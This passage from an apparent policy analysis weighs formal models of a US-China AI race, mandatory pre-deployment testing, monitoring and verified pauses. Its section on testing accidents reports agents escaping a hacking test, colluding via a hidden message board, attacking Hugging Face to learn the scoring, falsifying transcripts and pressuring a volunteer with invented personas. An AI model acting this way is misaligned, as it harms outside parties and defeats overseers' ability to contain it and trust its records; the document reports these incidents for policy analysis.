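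In one example, a laggard at the lowest level has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster when it deploys. If it catches up to the middle level, it can deploy an equally capable system with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Helping the laggard catch up could therefore make the race safer.

Closing the gap makes the race safer only if the laggard would otherwise gamble. It gambles when it cares a lot about losing to the leader and its weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. If it cares less about losing, or its technology is too weak, it waits, and closing the gap makes the race more dangerous by bringing it back into contention. The paper compares this to a foot race. Runners who are level have little need to cheat, and runners far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also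 deploy early, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

Even with full information, a narrow gap between rivals is not always worse than a wider one. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat catching up as a gain in competitive strength. Stafford and colleagues treat it as also bringing understanding, which lets a state reach the same level of capability more safely. Which account fits AI better probably depends on how a laggard catches up. A company that reproduces a rival's research may learn how to control the result, but one that steals a finished model gets the capability without much of the understanding.

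In the same model, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. If the chance is above about 20 percent, neither deploys while one is ahead of the other. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster, because the states would start using a version they had previously held back. A passed safety test might have a similar effect by persuading a cautious government that its strongest model is safe enough to use.

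### What monitoring changes near the end

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two identical, risk-neutral states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The state that deploys pays a cost *I*. With probability π, deployment succeeds and brings a prize worth *V*; with probability 1 − π, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize.

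Suppose *I* is 10, *V* is 100, *D* is 500 and π is 80 percent. Deploying brings an average payoff of 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. A state that lets its rival deploy gets no prize and faces the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so its average payoff is −100. Each state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, although it would be better off if neither did. Raising *D* to 1,000 lowers the payoffs to −130 and −200, but deploying first is still better by 70. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

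The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which states have not yet started racing and can both hold back if they fear an accident more than they value going first. Tan argues that with the race under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate.

Reliable monitoring can change that belief. If it shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can compare −30 with the zero it gets if nobody deploys, rather than with −100. It can then choose to wait and make its system safer.

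Monitoring calms a race only while the rival is far from ready to deploy. Tan warns that a lagging state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, so monitoring could calm most of the race and then set off a sprint at the end. The paper does not work through the case of a leader that sees a rival close behind, but the same reasoning suggests that the leader would no longer have time to spare and would hurry too. Tan argues these points informally, without proof, and assumes perfect monitoring. To prevent the sprint, Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the gains.

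What monitoring reveals about a rival's safety also matters. If one state thinks its rival has only a 70 percent chance of succeeding, the expected loss from letting the rival go first rises from 100 to 150, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 120. Tan calls the difference a "saviour premium". Publishing evidence that a rival is careless could therefore strengthen the case for beating it. In July, for example, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. That finding concerned misuse, not loss of control, but it could still lead a state to think its rival is careless.

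### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

In the opening paper of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries more about a state that has to guess how close its rival is than about one that knows its rival is close. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether its rival's weapons are defensive assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. Her example is the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other.

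She reaches an unusual conclusion from this: faster AI development could be safer if it shortens the ambiguous period before AGI and if governments can watch it happen. She also thinks AGI could help leaders forecast how a rival would react in a crisis. She assumes moderate transparency, including published evaluations and visible signs of how much computing power companies use. She admits that opening up could hurt a state whose rival stays secret, and suggests small steps that each side can verify.

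The history only partly supports her argument. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after the Americans discovered how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, so better information about weapons was not enough to prevent it.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger. As evidence, Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. External testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures explain part of the change, but Brundage doubts that they explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found.

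This supports the formal models' shared assumption that developers give up some safety under pressure to keep up. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate faster than people can intervene, and that a state might attack if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He does not oppose openness, and calls for common safety standards with independent auditing.

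Kreps and Brundage therefore disagree more about pace than about publishing test results. Kreps's case for speed also depends on how long the ambiguous period would otherwise last, because there is less to gain by racing through a period that would be short anyway. In 2025 she expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace fits the shorter forecast better.

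An accurate picture of a rival might not always be reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which preventive war depends less on whether a state has a weapons programme than on how close the programme seems to completion. A test result that indicated when a rival would reach a feared capability might alarm a state more than the uncertainty that Kreps wants to remove.

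### How wide is the gap between American and Chinese models?

Measurements published in 2026 put the gap between American and Chinese AI at anywhere from a couple of weeks to about ten months. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied two months.

Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking run by Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The article's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

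Yet K3 did much worse at hacking. It completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. Even so, a model can evidently match its rivals in ordinary conversation and still be much worse at hacking.

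Other studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, an imperfect substitute for comparing countries, though Chinese companies lead the open-weight field. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

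Applying the race model to these figures requires comparing the gap with the time a developer could save by abandoning every precaution. In the model, dropping from complete safety to none improves a state's performance by one unit, so if that would save six months, a four-month gap is worth two-thirds of a unit. The table uses an enmity of 0.8, as before, and assumes that any lead wins. The savings of one month and six months are invented, and the percentages illustrate the model's behavior rather than estimate the likelihood of a disaster.

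| Estimate of the gap | Chance of disaster if dropping all precautions saves one month | If it saves six months |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4) | 0% | 0% |
| Four months (Epoch AI, open and closed models) | 0% | 17% |
| Two months (DeepSeek's own choice of tests) | 0% | 58% |
| Two weeks (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Kimi K3) | 38% | 90% |

If precautions take only the days or weeks that external testers now get, nearly all the estimates show a comfortable lead. But if serious safety work takes six months, whether the race looks calm or dangerous can depend on the choice of benchmark. Because the estimates disagree, each government can find a credible figure that supports its fears, so publishing test results does not yet produce public information in the sense used in models of the race. Every estimate also covers released AI models, while the gap that matters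 may be between the ones companies use internally.

Decisiveness is harder to judge, but it was probably fairly low in 2026. An AI model's lead seldom lasted more than a few months, and no release settled the contest between the two countries. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness makes such a race safer even if the gap is narrow. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few weeks could grow instead of disappearing, and the same disclosures could become dangerous. Their model therefore provides a stronger case for publishing results now than near the end of such a race.

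China also seems to have technology good enough to gamble with, one of Stafford and colleagues' conditions for a dangerous laggard. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. But Z.ai had delayed releasing that model's weights while it strengthened its controls, and MiniMax kept some of M4's capabilities out of the public version. At least in what they released, these companies behaved more like laggards that expect another chance than like ones desperate to win.

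## What happens when one state requires testing on its own?

Neither the United States nor China has made outside tests for dangerous capabilities a legal condition of release, so nobody has seen how one would react if the other did. Arguments about a one-sided law rest on formal models, Cold War parallels and inference. Such a law would probably reduce the risk of an accident that hurts both countries, but it would do little to convince a rival of peaceful intentions. Testing at public release seems less likely to give away a lead than is commonly feared. But it would miss the models that a company uses only internally, and a decisive lead would probably come from those.

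### Accidents that would harm both sides

Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman add that a country that built a system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would itself be in danger if it lost control of that system. A government that tests its own companies' models therefore protects itself, even if its rival does nothing in return.

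Safety methods can also spread. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect states to share and adopt methods for controlling AI for similar reasons, and think that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. They are writing about safety research, not testing laws. A testing law could help by making someone develop and pay for good tests, but some tests would be harder to share than information about locks because they show the recipient how to get more hacking ability out of a model.

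The value of one country's testing depends on how the other responds. Suppose each of two countries independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms both, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. If testing halves the risk in one country, the combined risk falls to 14.5 percent. But if the other country hurries to take advantage and its own risk rises to 15 percent, the combined risk returns to just over 19 percent. Britain's business secretary had a similar problem in mind when he said that no one country could pass a law for frontier AI.

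Katzke and Futerman think a rational rival would have little reason to hurry. They argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Suppose a state gets a payoff of 4 if both it and its rival hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. It does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. A testing law in the rival state could change its choice by raising that estimate from, say, 45 to 55 percent. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

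Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A government that thinks it could easily control such a system would put a higher value on winning alone and might see a prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They note the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and trace much of the talk of a race to American companies and politicians. But in 2026 both Chinese officials and MiniMax moved towards limiting foreign access to the strongest models, which makes the picture a little less reassuring.

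### Why testing is a weak signal of restraint

A government that slows its own companies might hope to show that it has no plan to dominate anyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine when a rival should believe this. They consider a United States on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They define restraint as a decision not to use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They do not discuss testing laws, so applying their argument to one is an inference.

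In the model, the leader can first give up *m* to look restrained. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If it does not, an aggressive leader gains *V* by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing by doing so.

Suppose *c* is 10, *V* is 50, and the leader loses *m* whatever it does later. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and then collects the 50. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would, so accepting it doesn't show that the leader is restrained.

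The signal works better if the leader is penalized only when it breaks its promise. A penalty of at least 50 for exploiting the advantage would deter even an aggressive leader, so the rival could stand down without knowing which kind of leader it faced.

A country bears most of the burdens of mandatory testing whatever it does later. Developers pay fees, lose weeks of sales and hand over information, and they get none of this back if their government turns out to be peaceful. China could reason that a United States seeking dominance would accept a month's delay as readily as a restrained one.

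A testing law would constrain a government only if it penalized later aggression, for example by forcing officials to answer to Congress whenever they bypassed a test for a military model. Patell and Guest propose related measures, including public procedures for changing the rules that government AI systems follow and stronger congressional control over first strikes. They doubt that such penalties would be enough on their own, because a state with overwhelming power might no longer care much about its reputation.

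Intentions can also change. A rival that trusts today's American leaders may not trust the next ones, and the White House's view of AI testing changed within months in 2026. A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order, which favours legislation.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other governments. Under that uncertainty, even a small change in the rival's beliefs might prevent a war.

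Suppose China puts those three chances at 40, 50 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 10 percent chance of ruin. If ruin would be 12 times as bad as a war certain to prevent it, China would attack whenever the chance of ruin was above 8.3 percent. A testing law that lowered the third figure to 40 percent would reduce the chance of ruin to 8 percent and avert the attack. But if the test results also convinced China that American AI was stronger than it had thought, raising the second figure to 60 percent, the chance of ruin would be 9.6 percent and China would still attack.

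Patell and Guest see the same risk in their proposal for more oversight of secret weapons programmes. More oversight might reassure a rival about how the United States would use AI-designed weapons, but it might also lead the rival to think such weapons were coming.

### An agency to talk to

Diplomats give up nothing by offering private assurances, so a rival has little reason to believe them. Patell and Guest still think that regular contact is useful. It gives fresh evidence to a rival that fears intentions have changed, and lets the United States find out whether anyone believes its commitments. It also gives governments channels for negotiating commitments that require them to give something up.

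A testing agency could give these talks a technical subject. Its staff could explain how they test models, compare methods with foreign counterparts and share news of accidents. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step.

None of this strictly requires a mandate, since CAISI and AISI exist without one. But a law would probably give the agency more staff and access to models that companies would rather not volunteer. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year.

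CAISI would be an awkward partner for China because one of its official tasks is to assess "adversary" systems. Chinese officials would have to assume that American intelligence agencies could learn anything they told CAISI. The two countries' testing agencies would need to agree on what each could record before discussing anything sensitive, similar to the agreement for the joint US-Soviet nuclear measurements of 1988.

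### How much of a lead would testing cost?

Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it would make the United States lose ground to competitors. Existing tests are short compared with most estimates of the American lead. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days. A 30-day delay is about an eighth of the eight-month lead CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4 and a quarter of the four-month lag Epoch AI found between open and closed models, but twice the two-week gap reported after Kimi K3's release.

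A mandatory system might be slower. Sexton, who supports one, warns that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. China's content check can be much quicker, but hacking tests take more work.

A fixed delay at public release does not grow with each new model, because the developer can use the finished model to build the next one while it waits. If every American model is held back for 30 days, the whole series runs 30 days late. The developer also loses some revenue, which may limit what it can spend on chips.

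A test before internal use slows the developer more, because it has to keep working with its old model. Suppose a new model would speed up research by 20 percent. In 30 days, the developer would make as much progress with it as in 36 days without it, so a 30-day test would set the developer back six days. With three such models a year, it would lose 18 days annually, and a four-month lead would last more than six years.

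If each model instead doubled the pace of research, every wait would mean losing a full 30 days, and the same lead would be gone in about 16 months. Both calculations assume the rival keeps to the old pace. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but several models contributed to that over about a year, so a single model's effect is probably closer to the 20 percent case for now.

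A lead can also be useful because it leaves time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington would use the time for safety. A testing law would not address the risk of preventive war, but it would partly address the second concern by obliging developers to use some of the lead for safety work.

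Skipping precautions can also waste time. After its models attacked outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

### Models that never go on sale

Testing at public release reduces a country's lead only a little because it doesn't restrict the main source of that lead, which is companies' internal use of models for AI research. Under the kind of law Sexton recommends, officials would decide whether a model was safe before it reached the public. Sexton also wants oversight throughout development, but unless that included the power to stop internal use, a company could have a model write code, run experiments and help build its successor before anyone decided whether it was safe. If AI research starts to compound, the lead will grow during that period.

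If a state required testing only at public release, a rival would see it carefully testing commercial products while the systems the rival feared most stayed outside the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the July attack. A test at public release would never have applied to that model.

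Supporters of such a test can reply that it covers the models most people could misuse, and that developers usually release something similar to their internal models before long. These are good reasons to have the test for domestic safety, but they are much less persuasive to a foreign government worried about what the United States could do with a lead of several months.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would feel safe only if it believed two things: that the powerful models it knows about cannot or will not help destroy it, and that no other powerful models exist. Pre-deployment testing offers some evidence about the first belief but none about the second. Even a model with reliable limits could help build a successor that lacks them.

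Testing before internal use would close part of this gap, and the SAFE AI Act would require it. But the rival would still have to take the government's word that companies were complying. The delay would also set research back most once AI was greatly speeding it up, so pressure to grant exceptions would be strongest at the point when testing was most important.

### Early access for security agencies

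Sexton argues that intelligence agencies must take part in testing because they hold classified information about the dangers. Executive Order 14409 already requires national security agencies to build the hacking benchmark. Some of these agencies also break into foreign networks, so a rival could see the tests as a way to choose weapons.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes several reasons for a rival to be suspicious. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that made it possible for their AI to run on classified systems. In June, reports emerged that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. That summer, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme to let approved private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, without excluding the use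 of AI.

Patell and Guest cite research on a much earlier case, the reaction of Chinese military writers to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that surpassed people at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing might therefore see a military purpose in American testing even if civilians ran all of it.

The Pentagon agreements also suggest that testing adds less military advantage than it appears to. A government that can buy a model, or ask a friendly company for it, does not need a testing law to get it. Testing may still give the government access a few weeks earlier, and to versions without safeguards. It can also uncover unknown flaws in common software, which the government could report to the makers or keep for its own attacks.

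A legislature could reduce the suspicion by having a civilian body run the tests, barring it from passing models to military units and requiring it to report any flaws it finds. Independent organisations would look even less like an arm of the military, but Sexton points out that they would find it harder to get classified information. A foreign government could not easily check that the testers were really separate from the military, so these rules would probably help most with a rival already inclined to believe them.

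### Secret results and false comfort

A rival that cannot see test results may assume the worst. Sexton notes that American officials lifted the June restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why or describing what had changed. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 faced no such order, so Sexton also raises the possibility that officials were hostile to Anthropic. A foreign government could not tell whether the restrictions came from a serious danger, a minor flaw or a political quarrel.

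This kind of guesswork can occur without a testing law, and the Fable 5 order was issued without one. A law could reduce the guesswork by requiring officials to publish which version they tested, the criteria they used and their decision, while keeping the hacking methods secret. More detail would not always calm a rival, since in formal models of a race, openness is dangerous when the gap is narrow and a small lead is decisive.

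The testing country could also become careless after a model passes. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI will make people complacent, just as they think decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about nuclear deterrence. A government that trusted a test result too much might connect the model to military systems or supervise it less, and a resulting accident could affect other countries.

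Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. That would reduce complacency if officials had the staff to retest models. Companies and governments could still become complacent without any tests, and they would have less evidence to correct their views.

### When the test causes the harm

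The OpenAI models that escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 had reduced safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which no person had told them to carry out. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

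Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

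For nine days, neither the victim nor the developer knew who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the American government.

Later that month, agents in a government's own hacking test acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access and the institute had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

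The AISI case did less damage but may matter more between states, because a foreign victim of the test could have traced the attack to a British government body. Victims of OpenAI's agents in other countries could blame a company instead.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these failures were different but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says.

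Neither accident came from a legal duty to test, and developers would run hacking tests without one. But a law that required more tests without regulating how testers ran them would create more chances for this kind of harm. A law could instead include rules for containment. After its accident, AISI began building live monitoring and added checks that each task had a solution. The solution checks also matter for safety, since OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board came from a group of tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

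Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent further escapes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. A rival that relied on such records would want a separate log that the model under test could not reach.

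A rival worried about stray attacks from a government's tests would gain more from live monitoring of those tests than from a promise to report escapes quickly. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face before it knew that its own agents were responsible.

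## What changes when testing is joined to verified limits?

A country that strictly limits its own AI development while a rival keeps racing can make a global catastrophe more likely, according to a formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026). If both countries pause and can check each other's compliance, the danger falls sharply, but the agreement's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits within two years. The paper comes closest to a direct comparison of acting alone and acting together, though its model covers only limits on development and does not include testing. The model's inputs are assumptions, so its percentages and dates illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

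### A limit on one side only

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe along the way. Both figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI.

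The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly and then slows, because it has less left to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

A simplified version of the model shows why. If the follower's own research moves at speed *a*, the initial gap is *G*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches a stationary leader in ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. When diffusion initially closes the gap four times as fast as the follower's own research does, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead.

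One domestic rule Gan examines, a monthly risk ceiling, slows the leader just enough to keep the danger below a set level and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The ceiling is the nearest stand-in for mandatory testing because a testing law that held back the most dangerous models would have a similar effect.

If we ignore the follower, the ceiling works as intended and lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But when the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the chance that either country causes a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The table shows results for several rules on the leader. The middle columns split the total by the country responsible and may not add up to it exactly because of rounding.

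| Rule for the leader | Chance of a global catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Chance if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research must use an older model | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Fixed shares of computing power: 5% for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

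The ceiling does badly because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's rate, time to almost catch up. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period and keep more computing power devoted to safety.

All but the last column assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If both carry on until they finish, the chance of a catastrophe is 99 percent with or without the ceiling.

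By the same reasoning, the design of a testing law affects when the delay occurs. Requiring a short test before any model is used internally would spread the delay out, whereas a power used only against the most dangerous models would concentrate it at the end. This is an inference from the theoretical model, and a real government could also change course if it saw its rival catching up.

### When both sides pause

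If both countries stop capability research for 12 months and continue their safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 27 percent, barely below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint pause can continue. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both countries finish, the chance is still 79 percent after a 24-month pause.

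Each country would gain from a joint pause but would gain more by cheating if its rival did not respond in time. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time. It gets 1 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, an open race follows, so a country does better by holding back once the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent.

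The response window is the time available to discover a breach and respond to it. At the start it is 12 months, the time the follower would need to reach the paused leader. If monitoring discovers a breach at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, an average rate of one discovery every 31 months is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

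The window shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A secret project that began a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring has to become more intensive as the window shrinks, and each country will accept that burden only up to the 1.5 it gains by not racing. At the assumed burden, monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls to 6.9 months.

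| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering a breach | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
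| The leader could also cheat faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never worthwhile |

The example stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. This gain holds as long as verifying the research adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

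The last row is worrying for the United States and China because some estimates published in 2026 put their models only weeks apart. A follower with equal computing power could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is too little time for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost of monitoring, though one could at least begin at half that cost.

Gan acknowledges that much depends on the chosen values. When the countries' payoffs are calculated with the same high risks as the simulation, cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the simulation the leader restarts when the pause ends and still finishes first.

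In the model, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and its only drawback is the resources it uses. The model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which are the security side of the transparency-security trade-off. Both omissions probably make cooperation look easier than it would be.

In the model, testing during a pause would also fail to detect that the response window was shrinking. A paused AI system would get the same score in month 1 and month 24, although the window would have shrunk by more than half. Governments would have to count chips to see the change.

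### Measures for what testing misses

Chip counts and data-centre audits are the main check on hidden models, which a state would not submit for testing. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. That concentration makes counting feasible for now. However, smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to open their military data centres.

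The chips also have to be counted before training starts. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a small drive. Barnett thinks it may be infeasible for a state to prove that it has deleted every copy.

Training declarations could make sudden advances less surprising. A developer would report the size and purpose of a large training run before it began, and testers would later check whether the finished model was about as capable as expected. Similarly, under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each told the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test would not look like an attack.

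A declaration would be less reliable for AI because computing power only partly determines what a model can do. The draft agreement discussed below cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The transformer design behind today's language models alone equaled about two years of such progress. An honestly declared training run could therefore still produce an unexpectedly capable model.

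Incident notices and hotlines address false alarms. If monitoring wrongly reported a breach once every 100 months on average, there would be a 30 percent chance of at least one false report during a 36-month pause, and a government that believed it might restart the race. A direct channel would let the accused state explain and offer evidence before that happened. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation.

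The channel helps only if the state knows what has happened. In the first week after the July attack on Hugging Face, an American denial would have been honest but wrong, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

The simplest pledge of non-interference, meant to address the fear of attack, would have each state promise not to sabotage the other's data centres or training runs. The promise would matter most to a state that had just declared where its chips were. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 contained a related pledge, which forbade each side from interfering with the other's means of checking compliance, including satellites.

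A pledge is easy to make and break, so it cannot do much alone. Chip counts could make an attack easier if no pledge or defence came with them. These measures probably work better together, but no government has tried the combination for AI, so this is an inference from the Cold War and from the gaps in testing.

### Plan A

Three proposals show how such measures might be combined. The most detailed is Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without their intervention. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*.

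The two countries reach their agreement in 2029. They declare their computing power and temporarily stop training new models, while inspectors check that chips run only existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, this requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Development stops again in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and restarts in 2040.

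The chip measures come first because the rest depends on them. *Introducing Plan A* lists joint control over new chips, shared knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centres that both sides can audit. The few companies that design and make advanced chips would deliver only to licensed customers.

Companies would still keep their weights private, for two reasons. First, a covert project that obtained a strong enough model could use it to speed up its own research, and in the scenario only two months separate AI that surpasses the top human experts from superintelligence. Second, users can easily remove the safeguards from a published model, which could then help someone make bioweapons.

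An unusual part of the plan is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, leaving neither with a large stock of computing power for an AI race.

In Gan's model, the countdown continues because computing power keeps growing, so a cap on new chips would stop it. Plan A instead calls for building more data centres to support safety research and relies on their destruction if the deal fails. The plan's five-year pause is far longer than any period of cooperation in Gan's main results, so the plan depends heavily on whether each side would destroy very expensive machines during a crisis.

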